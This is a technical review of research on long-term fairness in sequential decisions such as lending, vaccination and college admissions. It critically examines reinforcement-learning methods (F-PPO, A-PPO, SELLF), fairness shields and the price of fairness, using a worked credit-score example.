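| 17 | 0 | none |
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.14 to 0.86 |
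| 200 | 0.94 | 0.03 to 0.97 |
| 350 | 0.99 | 0.003 to 0.997 |

Hu, Lear and Zhang write that for yes-or-no decisions the constraint restricts swaps to probabilities close to 0.5. This is true of the early iterations, but by iteration 350, where their training charts end, action massaging can overturn almost any decision, so the threshold no longer protects profit much. Fewer swaps may be needed by then if the policy has become fairer, but the paper doesn't report how many took place.

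The limit is tighter in the other two simulations, incident monitoring and vaccination. τ is always 0.08 in the monitoring simulation. In the vaccination simulation, it starts at 0.01 at iteration 50 and reaches its maximum of 0.35 about 20 iterations later. Even 0.35 can be a weak limit when the policy chooses among many people, because two probabilities can differ by that much only if one of them is at least 0.35. A policy that spreads its choices widely may give nobody such a high probability.

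### Rewarding a smaller gap

To reduce the gap in features, which action massaging does not address directly, F-PPO adds a term to the advantage of each decision. The term depends on whether the short-term gap is within a tolerance (0.05 for loans) and on whether the feature gap shrinks or grows by the next step.

| | Feature gap shrinks | Feature gap grows |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term gap within the tolerance | Bonus equal to the reduction | No change |
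| Short-term gap above the tolerance | No change | Penalty equal to the increase |

The bonus or penalty is multiplied by a weight λ, which is 1 for loans. If the 1-Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores falls from 0.50 to 0.48 in a fair round, the decision's advantage therefore rises by 0.02. If the distance grows from 0.50 to 0.53 in an unfair round, the advantage falls by 0.03. When the distance falls in an unfair round or grows in a fair one, the goals conflict, and F-PPO leaves the advantage unchanged.

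Hu, Lear and Zhang describe the bonus as a reward for improving both kinds of fairness, but the rule is based on the size of the short-term gap, not on whether it has shrunk. If a bank cuts its short-term gap from 0.20 to 0.10 and also narrows the feature gap, it earns no bonus, because 0.10 is still above the tolerance. In a fair round, a decision that widens the feature gap incurs no penalty.

The fairness term also accounts for only the next step. Hu, Lear and Zhang chose reinforcement learning for long-term fairness because it maximises total reward over time, but their algorithm's estimates of future reward include only the bank's profit, and it applies the fairness term afterwards. If a loan helps a borrower qualify for further loans, and those loans narrow the feature gap ten steps later, the first loan gets no fairness bonus for that change. A penalty in the reward itself would count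 such delayed effects, but Hu, Lear and Zhang don't test one.

*Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a method with a similar name, fair-PPO, that does include a penalty aimed at future decisions, along with one for disparities in past outcomes. In a simulated game about collecting resources, fair-PPO was fairer than ordinary PPO on every measure, though its players earned less.

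F-PPO's term is also noisy. The measured feature gap changes at every step as one applicant enters the 300-person window and another leaves. With about 150 people per group, replacing a group member with someone three steps higher raises the group's average in the window by 0.02 steps. If a repayment moves 1% of the group up by one step, the next applicant's expected score rises by at most 0.01 steps, and the average in the window by less than 0.0001. The bonus or penalty for a single loan therefore depends mostly on who happens to apply next. Training on many decisions can average out this noise, but each decision provides little useful signal.

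On average, noise in the measured gap rewards decisions that keep the short-term gap within the tolerance, even if those decisions don't affect the features. This happens because a random fall in the measured gap adds a bonus only in a fair round, and a random rise adds a penalty only in an unfair one.

### Learning from decisions the policy did not draw

After action massaging swaps a decision, F-PPO updates the policy as if the policy had sampled the replacement itself, which can distort the update. In ordinary PPO, a decision with probability 0.01 makes up about 1% of the recorded decisions in that state. If action massaging always chooses that decision, it makes up all of them. The standard correction is *importance sampling*, which weights each recorded decision by its probability under the policy divided by the system's probability of taking it.

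Hu, Lear and Zhang argue that they don't need this correction, because F-PPO does not learn from the decisions of a different policy. This is hard to accept, since the network with the swaps makes different decisions from the network alone and is therefore in effect a different policy.

For example, suppose the policy approves applicants at 650 with probability 0.5, and action massaging turns every refusal in group B into a loan. If we ignore later rounds and the fairness term, a loan loses 0.5 units on average and a refusal costs nothing, so ordinary PPO would lower the approval probability. With the swaps, every recorded decision is a loan. The second network therefore learns to predict an average loss of 0.5 units for these applicants, which gives a loan an advantage of zero. The update leaves the approval probability at 0.5, even though refusing would be more profitable.

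Importance sampling could not correct this case, because the data contain no refusals to reweight. Another option would be to treat the swaps as part of the environment and credit the outcome to the decision the policy originally drew. This would remove most of the bias if the swaps stayed in place after training. But Hu, Lear and Zhang want the swaps to encourage fair decisions, and training would not push the policy to make the fair decision itself if the result were the same either way.

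Some bias may be acceptable in exchange for fairer decisions during training, but it means the usual justification for PPO's update no longer applies. Hu, Lear and Zhang also don't prove that action massaging keeps the short-term gap below a given limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints*, Deng, Sun and colleagues (2022) also require group fairness at each time step, and they prove limits on both the loss of reward and the violation of fairness. Their results apply to simpler problems, with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

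It is unclear whether the swaps continue after training. Hu, Lear and Zhang say that short-term fairness must hold during both training and evaluation, but their algorithm covers only training, and Hu repeats it unchanged. If the swaps continue during evaluation, the low short-term gaps may partly result from the simulator's information about who will repay. If they stop, the policy has learned to keep the gap low without them, which would be a more impressive result.

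### A-PPO and its fairness penalties

The main competing method in Hu, Lear and Zhang's tests is A-PPO, which Yu and colleagues introduced in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*. A-PPO also changes the advantage, but without swaps or bonuses. For loans, it measures unfairness as the difference between groups' approval rates among applicants who will repay, so it is not designed to bring the groups' scores together.

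Two penalties apply when this difference exceeds a chosen tolerance. The first is the excess over the tolerance, and the second is any increase in the difference by the next step. If the tolerance is 0.05 and the difference grows from 0.12 to 0.15, the penalties are 0.07 and 0.03 before weighting.

The penalty for the existing excess probably has little effect. It depends on the situation before the decision, so it lowers the advantage of approval and refusal equally and does not push the policy toward either. PPO's limit on large updates can give this penalty a small effect, but only the penalty for a further increase differs between the two decisions.

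Yu and colleagues prefer to change the advantage rather than add a penalty to the reward. They argue that a reward penalty requires the designer to choose a questionable trade-off between profit and fairness, which the algorithm may exploit in unwanted ways. But A-PPO also requires the designer to set weights, which in the monitoring simulation are 0.05 for the original advantage and 0.32 and 0.63 for the two penalties.

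They compared A-PPO with R-PPO, a version whose reward includes a penalty for unfairness, in the same three kinds of simulation that Hu, Lear and Zhang later used. The difference was clearest in a difficult version of the monitoring task, where six units of attention had to cover ten locations. There, A-PPO was fairer and earned more reward. It was also about as fair as constrained policy optimisation, an established method that took two to three times as long to train. A-PPO's lead over R-PPO was smaller in the loan simulation, and the two performed about equally well in the vaccination simulation.

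The loan simulation also included the well-informed equal-opportunity bank described earlier. A-PPO did not have that bank's information about scores and repayment chances, yet it earned more over ten runs and was nearly as fair. This is a good result by Yu and colleagues' own measure. Hu, Lear and Zhang then examined what happens to the scores.

### The three simulations

Hu, Lear and Zhang trained each policy in one simulator and tested it in another with the same rules. They report the results as charts of averages, so the table below gives mainly rankings.

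| Simulation | Test runs | Short-term gap | Feature gap | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 10 | F-PPO, A-PPO and the equal-opportunity bank below 0.1, PPO much higher | F-PPO lowest and falling, A-PPO highest and rising | Similar for all |
| Incident monitoring | 10 | A-PPO lowest, F-PPO relatively low | F-PPO lowest, A-PPO among the worst | F-PPO high, A-PPO among the worst |
| Vaccination | 200 | A-PPO lowest, F-PPO much lower than PPO | F-PPO lowest | A rule of thumb highest, A-PPO lowest |

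The loan simulation provides the clearest evidence that short-term fairness is not enough for long-term fairness. A-PPO kept the difference in approval rates among future repayers below 0.1, but the groups' scores moved apart. One likely reason is that the stronger group starts with more future repayers. In the running example, if a bank approves 90% of future repayers in each group, 72 people in group A and 63 in group B repay and move up. Defaults also affect the gap, but equal approval rates among repayers alone do not give the weaker group more chances to improve.

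F-PPO also kept the short-term gap below 0.1, while its feature gap shrank and the bank earned a similar amount. This shows the two goals are compatible under the simulator's rules. It is weaker evidence that F-PPO is a better algorithm than A-PPO, because only F-PPO's training objective included the feature gap. A fairer comparison would make A-PPO's penalties target the feature gap too.

In the monitoring simulation, the "features" are the incident rates at different locations. The agent distributes a fixed number of attention units among the locations, and each unit can catch one incident. Attention lowers a location's future incident rate, while neglect raises it. Short-term fairness means giving every location equal attention, and long-term fairness means equal incident rates.

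These goals conflict because a policy that always divides attention equally never closes the gap. Suppose two locations have incident rates of 6 and 2, and each unit of attention lowers the rate by 0.1. If both receive three units, both rates fall by 0.3 and the difference stays at 4. If the first receives four units and the second receives two, the difference shrinks to 3.8, but the first location gets 67% of the attention. This conflict may explain why A-PPO had the best short-term result and one of the worst long-term results.

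Hu, Lear and Zhang also compare F-PPO with "CPO", which they list among human-designed policies and describe as aiming to discover the most incidents. In Yu and colleagues' work, CPO is constrained policy optimisation, a learning algorithm, and the policy that aims to discover the most incidents is a separate, greedy rule. It is therefore unclear which of the two F-PPO beat in this simulation.

The vaccination simulation follows a disease through a social network, which an algorithm has divided into two communities. At each step, the policy can vaccinate one person. A healthy person's risk of infection rises with the number of infected neighbours. With a 50% chance of transmission from each, a person with two infected neighbours has a 75% risk. The short-term measure compares the number of vaccines per new infection in the two communities, and the long-term measure compares their members'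 health.

A simple rule called Max vaccinates the healthy person with the most infected neighbours. It earned the highest reward, which here is the share of uninfected people, but it was also the least fair policy. F-PPO had the smallest difference in health between the communities, but A-PPO was fairer in the short term.

Yu and colleagues reported almost the opposite. In their simulation, also with 200 runs, A-PPO earned more than Max. Two differences may explain this. Their version of Max chose people by their total number of neighbours, infected or not, so it was probably a weaker rule. Their comments on the results also suggest that the reward in the charts included a penalty for unfairness, which would favour policies trained to avoid it. For the monitoring task, they state that the evaluation included such a penalty. This makes their finding that A-PPO improves both utility and fairness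 less surprising, at least outside the loan simulation, where they report the bank's cash.

Hu, Lear and Zhang also trained a version called F-PPO-L, which keeps the long-term fairness term but omits action massaging. During 350 training iterations in the loan simulation, F-PPO kept the short-term gap low, while F-PPO-L did not do so reliably. The other two simulations gave similar results, so action massaging works as intended during training.

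The experiments did not include the reverse case, with action massaging but without the long-term fairness term. That test would show how much of the fall in the feature gap comes from the bonuses and penalties. This matters because the loan signal is so noisy, and because swaps that change who gets a loan also affect the scores. The results support F-PPO as a whole, but they don't show which part narrows the gap.

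### Fairness shields and their guarantees

Whereas F-PPO alters decisions so that the policy can learn from them, a *fairness shield* alters decisions after a model has made them, without retraining the model. It monitors the sequence of decisions and flips some when the running record becomes unfair. Earlier shields typically left decisions alone until the record was about to cross a limit, then forced the outcome. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) proposes shields that flip decisions at random, with a probability that grows as the record becomes less fair.

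Their main example is a website that shows advertisements from two companies. Both bid the same amount, so each should get half the space, but the system chooses company A 55% of the time. The designer picks a *pivot*, a share at which the shield never intervenes, and a curve that sets the flipping probability for every other share. When company A's running share is above the pivot, the shield flips some choices from company A to company B, and when it is below, the shield does the reverse.

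Cano and colleagues prove that the share converges to 50% if the flipping probability at a share of 50% is (0.55 − 0.5) / 0.55, or 1 in 11. In the long run, the shield then changes 5% of all decisions, the difference between 55% and 50%. The pivot has to be below 50%, because if it were exactly 50%, flipping would stop there and the share would settle somewhere between 50% and 55%.

Cano and colleagues also prove a limit on the probability of unfairness during finite runs. If the designer tolerates a share between 40% and 60%, the chance of being outside that range after t decisions is at most 2 × e^(−t/3200). This is about 9% after 10,000 decisions. After 1,000 decisions the formula gives more than 100%, which is too loose to be useful. They acknowledge that the bound is loose early in a run and calculate the exact risk for that period. The theorem assumes that the unaltered share is within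 the tolerated range. Some of their experiments do not meet this condition, including one with an unaltered share of 30% and a tolerated range from 40% to 60%.

A two-group version of the shield can enforce demographic parity. The bank's cut-off at 700 approves 60% of group A and 20% of group B. To remove this difference in the long run, the shield would need to flip 2 in 7 of group A's approvals and 2 in 7 of group B's refusals, which leaves both groups with an approval rate of about 43%. The shield uses only each applicant's group and the bank's decision, so it doesn't have to identify future repayers.

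But the shield also ignores scores. A refused applicant with a score of 600 is as likely to receive a loan as one with 650, whereas F-PPO at least starts by swapping only uncertain decisions. In the running example, flipping at these rates would reduce the bank's first-round profit from 40 units to about 14. The gap between the groups' average scores would still grow from 30 points to about 43, although the cut-off alone would widen it to 51. Cano and colleagues use "long-term fairness" to mean that the running record of decisions converges to a target, which does not require the groups' features to converge.

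The experiments used standard income, credit and reoffending data. Each test covered 50 people and was repeated ten times, so each result covers 500 people. The new shield changed about 25 of the 500 decisions on average, and the final difference in approval rates averaged 0.026. One earlier shield changed almost as many decisions and ended with an average difference of 0.036. Another changed about 6 and ended with an average difference of 0.072. The people came from fixed datasets, so earlier decisions had no effect on later applicants.

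Feedback weakens the guarantees, because lending changes people's scores and therefore the model's approval rates. For a single stream of decisions with changing rates, Cano and colleagues can guarantee only that the share stays within a range. If the flipping probability is 4 × (share − 0.5)², the share will eventually stay between 25% and 75%, apart from ever smaller deviations, regardless of the underlying decisions. The shield can guarantee a narrower range if it intervenes more aggressively.

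## What does the trade-off cost, and who pays?

A fairness shield that equalised approval rates would cost the bank in the running example about 26 of its 40 units of first-round profit. Even the cheapest policy with equal approval rates costs 20. The *price of fairness* expresses such a loss as a share of the best profit available without the requirement:

price of fairness = 1 − (best profit with the requirement) / (best profit without it)

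Demographic parity therefore has a price of 50% in the bank's first round. Jabbari and Wang instead study the price of limiting the gap between the groups' average scores after the bank's decisions. They sort applicants into four kinds by what the bank and the applicant can expect from a loan.

| | Score expected to rise | Score expected to fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bank expects a profit | Profitable and improving | Extractive candidate |
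| Bank expects a loss | Investment candidate | Unprofitable and degrading |

In the running example, applicants at 700 are profitable and improving, those at 650 are investment candidates, and those at 600 are unprofitable and degrading. None are extractive candidates, though applicants at 600 would be if a default cost the bank only 1 unit.

### The price in one round

The two groups start 30 points apart, and the most profitable policy widens the gap to 51. The table shows the bank's cheapest way of meeting stricter limits.

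| Largest gap allowed | Loans in group A | Loans in group B | Profit | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 points | 60 | 20 | 40 | 0% |
| 40 points | 39 | 20 | 29.5 | 26% |
| 30 points | 20 | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 19.5 points | 0 | 20 | 10 | 75% |
| 18 points | 0 | 40 | 0 | 100% |

A limit on the gap can be expensive for the bank without benefiting the group it is meant to help. Group B gets no additional loans until the limit falls below 19.5 points. Above that level, the bank meets the limit by refusing good applicants in group A, which costs it about 1 unit of profit for each point by which the gap shrinks. Lending to group B's investment candidates costs almost 7 units per point.

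Jabbari and Wang prove that the share of profit lost in one round can approach 100% even when the groups are almost identical. Suppose 99% of each group has no chance of repaying. The remaining 1% of group A is certain to repay, while the remaining 1% of group B has a slightly lower score and a two-in-three chance of repaying. All the bank's profit comes from that 1% of group A. Lending to them adds 75 points to each of their scores, which raises the group's average by 0.75 points. If the limit on the gap is 0.075 points, the bank can lend to only about a tenth of these borrowers and loses about 90% of its profit.

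The proof assumes that the bank makes no loans expected to hurt both itself and the borrower. Otherwise, the bank could meet the limit by using such loans to lower group A's average.

This result depends on a very strict limit. In the same example, a limit of 1 point would cost the bank nothing. When groups differ in only a few of their members, lending can't move their averages far apart, so the bank loses a large share of its profit only if the limit is even smaller. Jabbari and Wang also give conditions that guarantee a smaller loss, but the guarantee never rules out losing seven eighths of the profit.

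Jabbari and Wang calculated the one-round loss for two simulated populations. One had scores from 0 to 100, with group averages of 80 and 60. The other used the credit scores of white and Black Americans. In both, the loss fell to zero once the limit was loose enough, but the credit data needed a looser limit relative to the range of scores. The credit scores were the only real data. Jabbari and Wang assumed that the chance of repayment rises evenly from 0 at the bottom of the scale to 1 at the top.

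### Spreading the cost over many rounds

Jabbari and Wang are more optimistic about repeated decisions. The bank in their model keeps lending to people whose scores it expects to rise, including investment candidates. These borrowers tend to reach the highest possible score, where they are also most profitable. The early losses then stop while the profits continue, so the losses become an ever smaller share of the total. In their proof, the most profitable long-run policy also raises these borrowers to the highest score, so fairness costs a patient bank little because it would make the same loans for profit alone.

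A loss that is a small share of total profit can still be large in the early rounds. Suppose fairness costs a bank 20 of its 40 units of profit in each of the first five rounds and nothing afterwards. The bank loses 25% of its total profit over 10 rounds, 2.5% over 100 and 0.25% over 1,000. These figures weight every round equally, as Jabbari and Wang do. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss never falls below about 20%, however long the bank continues.

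The groups' scores converge partly because the scale has a ceiling. If two people start with 80 and 60 points on a scale that ends at 100, and each gains 2 points a round, they are still 20 points apart after ten rounds. The gap closes over the next ten rounds only because the first person has reached 100 and can't gain any more.

The policy also never lends to people who are expected to lose from a loan. In the running example, these are the 20 people in group A and the 40 in group B at 600. If everyone else reached 850, the top of the scale, group A's average would be 800 and group B's 750, so the gap would grow from 30 points to 50.

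In their first theorem for many rounds, Jabbari and Wang state that the gap shrinks by at least a set amount, but their proof doesn't account for a larger share of one group reaching the top. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, 90% of group A and 50% of group B start at 60 and almost never default, while everyone else starts at 10 and nearly always defaults. This population can satisfy all the theorem's conditions. The group averages start 20 points apart, but once everyone who started at 60 has reached 100, they are 36 points apart.

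The theorem's claim about the trade-off has a further condition. The limit on the gap must cover the scores of the people who never get loans, averaged over their whole group, plus an allowance for group A's initial advantage. With an allowance of 20 points, the limit in this example would be 25. This is larger than the initial gap, but the final gap of 36 still exceeds it.

The first theorem also assumes that defaults are very rare among the people who get loans. If their chance of default is at most f, the bank can expect to lose money on one of them only when a default costs more than (1 − f)/f times what a repayment earns. That threshold is 99 times for f = 1% and 999 times for f = 0.1%, while the ratio in the running example is 4. At realistic ratios, the assumption therefore leaves no investment candidates, so the theorem hardly applies to lending at an initial loss.

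The theorem in which a score changes only after many loans allows more defaults, but it assumes that a loan is expected to raise everyone's score. If a repayment adds 2 points and a default subtracts 2, a 100-round plan needs more than 90 loans per person in every round.

### A million simulated borrowers

Jabbari and Wang also simulated a million people over 100 rounds, with average scores of 90 and 70 in the two groups. They compared four policies:

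- a policy that maximises immediate profit
- an investment policy that maximises expected score growth
- separate cut-offs that keep the expected gap within a small limit
- a policy that forces the expected gap to zero in every round

Over five runs, the investment policy reduced the gap and earned more on average than the other three.

The published settings do not fit this result. A repayment earns the bank 2 units and a default costs it 2, so it profits from lending to anyone with a score above 50. A repayment adds 2 points to the score and a default subtracts 14, so a loan raises the expected score only for people who start above 87.5. The investment policy would start by lending to about two thirds of group A and almost nobody in group B, which would widen the gap. These settings also violate Jabbari and Wang's assumption that there are no extractive candidates, so the 14 is probably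 a misprint.

Correcting it creates a different problem. Almost all scores are well above 50, so if the point penalty for a default is small enough to satisfy the assumption, nearly everyone in both groups is profitable from the start. The simulation would then show the benefits of lending to profitable people but hardly test whether a bank can recover the cost of investing at a loss.

### The trade-off before and after deployment

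Valdrighi and colleagues tested more directly whether early losses lead to later gains. They used American credit scores and repayment rates to simulate 500,000 applicants, 88% white and 12% Black. For each of 200 fairness weights, they found the best pair of cut-offs for the original population. They applied these cut-offs once, updated everyone's score, and applied the same cut-offs again. The lender gained 1 unit from each repaid loan and lost 5 from each default.

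A higher fairness weight can never increase the lender's profit on the original population, but it can increase profit in the next round. For example, the lender breaks even on average on a first loan to a borrower whose chance of repayment is five in six. If the borrower repays and moves to a score with a repayment chance of 0.9, a second loan earns 0.4 units on average. If the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application and lose nothing more. The first loan therefore adds about 0.33 units to the next round's expected profit.

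Valdrighi and colleagues call one of the fairness measures *Rawlsian*, after the philosopher John Rawls. It is the refusal rate of the group with more refusals. Under this measure, very low fairness weights were poor choices for both the lender and applicants, as the theoretical result described earlier predicts. The range of weights that were poor for both depended on how much a repayment raised the score.

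| Points gained from a repayment | Weights that are too low | Cut-off for Black applicants at the top of that range |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | below 0.09 | about 620 |
| 75 | below 0.19 | about 580 |
| 150 | below 0.27 | about 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. The cut-off for white applicants stayed at about 600 throughout.

These figures leave out the lender's first-round losses, which are tiny for borrowers close to the break-even point but grow quickly below it. If, as before, a borrower who repays then has a 0.9 chance of repaying the next loan, a first loan to someone with a 0.8 chance of repaying loses 0.2 units and adds 0.32 to the next round. At 0.7, it loses 0.8 units and adds only 0.28. A lender that counted both rounds would lower its cut-off by less than the table suggests. The basic finding still holds, because some loans just below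 the break-even point gain more in the next round than they lose in the first.

### Borrowers who default

A policy can raise a group's average score while badly harming some of its members. Under Jabbari and Wang's first theorem, the bank lends only to people who have repaid every previous loan, so one default permanently ends a person's access to credit. Few people lose access under the theorem's assumption that each repayment cuts a borrower's chance of default by at least two-thirds. If 1% of borrowers default on their first loan, at most 1.5% ever default. With a constant 10% chance of default, about 65% would lose access within ten rounds.

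The fairness measures in Valdrighi and colleagues' simulation count refusals, so they reflect a defaulter's 150-point loss only if it leads to a later refusal. Whether lower cut-offs help the weakest applicants also depends on the assumption that a refusal lowers an applicant's score by 50 points. Under that assumption, a loan is better than a refusal for an applicant's expected score whenever the chance of repayment is above 44%, rather than the two thirds needed if refusals left scores unchanged.

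Another of their simulations shows that this harm may not be visible in a lender's results. Defaults lowered scores by 150 points, while repayments and refusals left them unchanged. As the fairness weight rose, the lender approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and the group's average chance of repayment fell. As in the case described earlier, the lender's accuracy still improved, but its profit did not. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the drawbacks of fairness, although Hu and Zhang, among others, use it to report the drawbacks of their method.

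### Refused applicants in the better-off group

In the running example, keeping the gap at 30 points means refusing 40 people in group A who each have a 90% chance of repaying. With each refusal, the bank loses half a unit on average, and the applicant loses an expected gain of 52.5 points and the use of the money. The price of fairness includes only the bank's loss.

Valdrighi and colleagues also tested an *egalitarian* measure, the difference between the groups' refusal rates. Under this measure, the lender could improve fairness by refusing more white applicants, and the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. Because white applicants were the large majority, the profit lost on them outweighed the gain from lending to more Black applicants, so the lender did best with no weight on fairness. Under the Rawlsian measure, white applicants kept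 their loans and the lender gained from a moderate weight on fairness, so who lost out depended largely on the measure.

When the number of places is fixed, admitting more of one group means admitting fewer of the other. *Policy Fairness and Unknown Bias Dynamics in Sequential Allocations* (Segal, George and Dimitrakakis, 2023) simulates a college with 150 places for every 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom belong to a disadvantaged group. Ability is distributed equally in both groups, but societal bias multiplies the disadvantaged applicants' chances of success by a factor between 0.7 and 1. In one version, the factor rises when the college admits more disadvantaged applicants, because the group gains role models.

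Their formulas make it possible to work out who loses. When the factor is 0.7, a college that wants as many successful students as possible this year admits nobody from the disadvantaged group, and about 134 of its 150 students succeed. It could remove the bias in one round by admitting 15% of each group. It would then admit 45 disadvantaged applicants with a 60% to 70% chance of success in place of 45 applicants from the other group with a 79% to 85% chance. The number of successful students would fall to about 126 in that round and rise to about 139 in every later one. The college would make up its loss within two more rounds, but the 45 applicants it turned away would not be compensated.

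Segal and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied how much the college valued the future. Over one round, the policies it chose when it valued the future more were fairer but produced fewer successful students. Over 150 rounds, those policies were fairer and produced more successful students.

### People who wait

Pursuing later fairness can also harm people in the disadvantaged group. In another version of the college simulation, bias falls when the disadvantaged students who are admitted do well compared with the other admitted students, so the college reduces bias by holding disadvantaged applicants to a higher admission standard. This helps future applicants, but some current disadvantaged applicants lose places they would otherwise have had.

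A definition of fairness based only on the final state leaves these people out. Segal and colleagues compare two policies that both remove bias after 20 steps. One discriminates at every step except the last, and the other only at the first. The two policies are equally fair if judged by the final state. Segal and colleagues therefore use a weighted sum of fairness at every step.

The harm from waiting for long-term fairness is harder to limit when the institution doesn't know how people will respond to its decisions. *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin, Raab and colleagues, 2023) uses reinforcement learning for this case. Its algorithms are designed to keep both total loss and total unfairness low over a long period, which can mean worse results early on.

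In one simulation, people copy whatever has worked for others in their group, and high approval rates make them less likely to become qualified. A short-sighted policy approved many people at first, and qualification suffered. The learning algorithm gave up some early utility, measured as the share of people who were both qualified and approved, and led both groups to high rates of qualification. This meant approving fewer qualified people in the early rounds, so the people harmed for the sake of the later improvement were the qualified people it turned down.

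However, the short-sighted policy was a weak baseline. This measure of utility has no penalty for approving unqualified people, so the best policy for a single round is to approve everyone, which a real lender would not do.

Another test used census data on income and did penalise such approvals. Yin and colleagues compared the same learning algorithm with and without a fairness penalty. Over 150 steps, the version with the penalty accumulated less unfairness but a larger total loss, so the trade-off remained even over a long period. By design, the weight on fairness rose steadily from almost nothing at the first step to its full value at the last, so people who applied early had the least protection.

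Yin and colleagues prove limits on how far one of their algorithms can exceed its targets for total loss and unfairness while it learns. The limit on the average excess shrinks with the square root of the number of *episodes*, so halving it takes four times as many. An episode is a complete run of many decision rounds (100 or 150 in the simulations), and each one can begin with a fresh population. A bank has only one population, and the algorithm's mistakes would affect its early applicants. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to justify such losses to the people affected, and that a true test would require deployment on a real population, which could be unethical.

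## What stands in the way of using these methods?

To use any of these methods, a bank would need to know how its decisions change the people they affect. The designers of a simulation specify these effects themselves, but a real bank has to learn them from records, and most records are unsuitable.

### Records that follow the same people

Common fairness datasets don't follow the same people over time. Gumucio and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness*, give the example of data from the American Community Survey, which samples people every year but doesn't track them.

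Several snapshots don't help much if they contain different people. Suppose 20% of group B score 700 this year and 30% do so next year. Perhaps 10 people in every 100 moved up, or perhaps all 20 who had scored 700 defaulted and fell while 30 others rose to 700. The effects of lending would be very different in these two cases.

A lender has records of its borrowers over time, but these borrowers already differed from refused applicants before getting loans, so a simple comparison of the two groups would mix the effect of the loans with those earlier differences. The lender could instead compare applicants just above its approval cut-off with those just below it, who are nearly alike. But this would show the effect of a loan only near the cut-off, and many of the simulated policies lend to people well below it.

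### Outcomes that only approved applicants reveal

Repayment is a *selective label*, meaning that the decision-maker, here a bank, sees the outcome only for the people it approves. But F-PPO and A-PPO both rely on a simulator that specifies which refused applicants would have repaid.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the shortcut of measuring fairness only among approved applicants doesn't work for three common criteria. The failure is most obvious for equal opportunity, which compares the two groups' approval rates among future repayers. Among approved applicants, that rate is 100% in both groups, so the measured gap is always zero. In the running example with the cut-off at 700, a bank that looked only at its own borrowers would find no gap, although the true gap is about 42 percentage points.

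The shortcut also fails for *qualification parity*, which requires the same share of each group to be qualified. Among the bank's borrowers, 90% of each group repay, but among all applicants, 80% of one group and 70% of the other would repay.

Defining long-term fairness by features makes the gap between groups easier to measure, because a bank records every applicant's score whether or not it grants the loan. But the bank still needs repayment outcomes to check that a given score means the same thing in both groups, and it may not see a refused applicant's later scores unless that person applies again.

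### Filling in the missing outcomes

The paper's alternative is to train a model that predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid, and to use these predictions wherever the true outcome is missing. For qualification parity, the measured gap is then

measured gap = true gap + (refusal rate in A × average error in A) − (refusal rate in B × average error in B),

where the error is how far the model overestimates repayment among refused applicants.

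The bank refuses 40 people in group A and 80 in group B. In both groups, 65% of them would repay. Suppose the model is right about group A but predicts 77.5% for group B. The bank then counts 62 future repayers among group B's refused applicants instead of 52. With the 18 borrowers in group B who repay, that makes 80 of the group's 100 applicants, or 80%, the same as in group A. The bank's figures then show no gap, although the true gap is still 10 percentage points. An algorithm that aims for a small measured gap could learn to exploit this kind of error.

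To guarantee a true gap of at most 5 points, the bank can keep both the measured gap and the part due to prediction errors below 2.5 points. If the bank refuses 80% of group B and the model makes no errors in group A, the model's average error in group B must stay below about 3 points.

The bank can't check that error directly, so it has to estimate it from the people it did approve. *Inverse propensity weighting* does this by giving extra weight to borrowers who resemble refused applicants. If the bank approves 5% of applicants at 650, each borrower there has to represent 19 people the bank refused. The method requires *overlap*, meaning every kind of applicant the bank might refuse must have had some chance of approval earlier. A hard cut-off at 700 violates this, because the bank never lends to anyone at 650 or 600 and so learns nothing about them.

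Meeting the condition costs money. If the bank lent to a random 5% of the 120 people it now refuses, it would make three loans to people with scores of 650 and three to people with scores of 600, and lose 4.5 of its 40 units of profit. Three loans at each score are also far too few to learn from, since estimating a 70% repayment rate to within about 3 percentage points takes roughly 900. The experiment could also harm the borrowers at 600, who could expect their scores to fall by 15 points each.

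### SELLF in a simulated bank

SELLF, the algorithm in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, builds on PPO and takes four steps during training.

1. It approves applicants at random according to the policy's probabilities, and uses the repayments it observes to train the prediction model, with the weights described above.
2. It fills in the missing outcomes and calculates the gap between groups.
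3. It lowers the advantage of decisions when the gap exceeds half the tolerance, using a penalty taken from A-PPO.
4. It penalises policies under which refused applicants look very different from approved ones, since predictions about them would then be unreliable.

The simulated bank gains 0.2 units from a repaid loan and loses 0.8 from a default, the same ratio as in the running example. Starting scores are based on the American credit data used in earlier studies. Each algorithm trained for 500,000 steps and then made decisions for another 10,000, with a tolerance of 0.05 for the equal-opportunity gap. The table gives averages over ten runs. The funds appear to include the 1,000 units that each bank starts with, so the last column subtracts them.

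| Algorithm | True gap | Funds | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.38 | 1,625 | 625 |
| A-PPO | 0.37 | 1,627 | 627 |
| FOCOPS | 0.41 | 1,627 | 627 |
| ELBERT | 0.30 | 1,630 | 630 |
| A-PPO with all true outcomes | 0.05 | 1,157 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 | 1,246 | 246 |
| SELLF with outright refusals | 0.05 | 1,326 | 326 |

FOCOPS is a general method for learning under constraints, and ELBERT targets the long-term benefit rate. Without the outcomes of refused applicants, A-PPO measures a gap of zero, so its penalty never applies and it behaves like ordinary PPO. Its good short-term results in other simulations may therefore not fully carry over to a real bank. The same may be true of F-PPO, which the experiment did not include.

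SELLF brings the gap within the tolerance but gives up about 60% of PPO's profit. It still earns more than the version of A-PPO that has access to every outcome. Extra information can't be a disadvantage in itself, so the difference probably comes from how the two algorithms learn. The researchers attribute it to the fact that SELLF approves riskier applicants. (Their text gives SELLF's gap as 0.05, but their table gives 0.03.) In the last row, the bank refuses anyone whose approval probability is below 25%. This breaks the overlap condition, but the gap stays at the tolerance and the bank keeps about half of PPO's profit.

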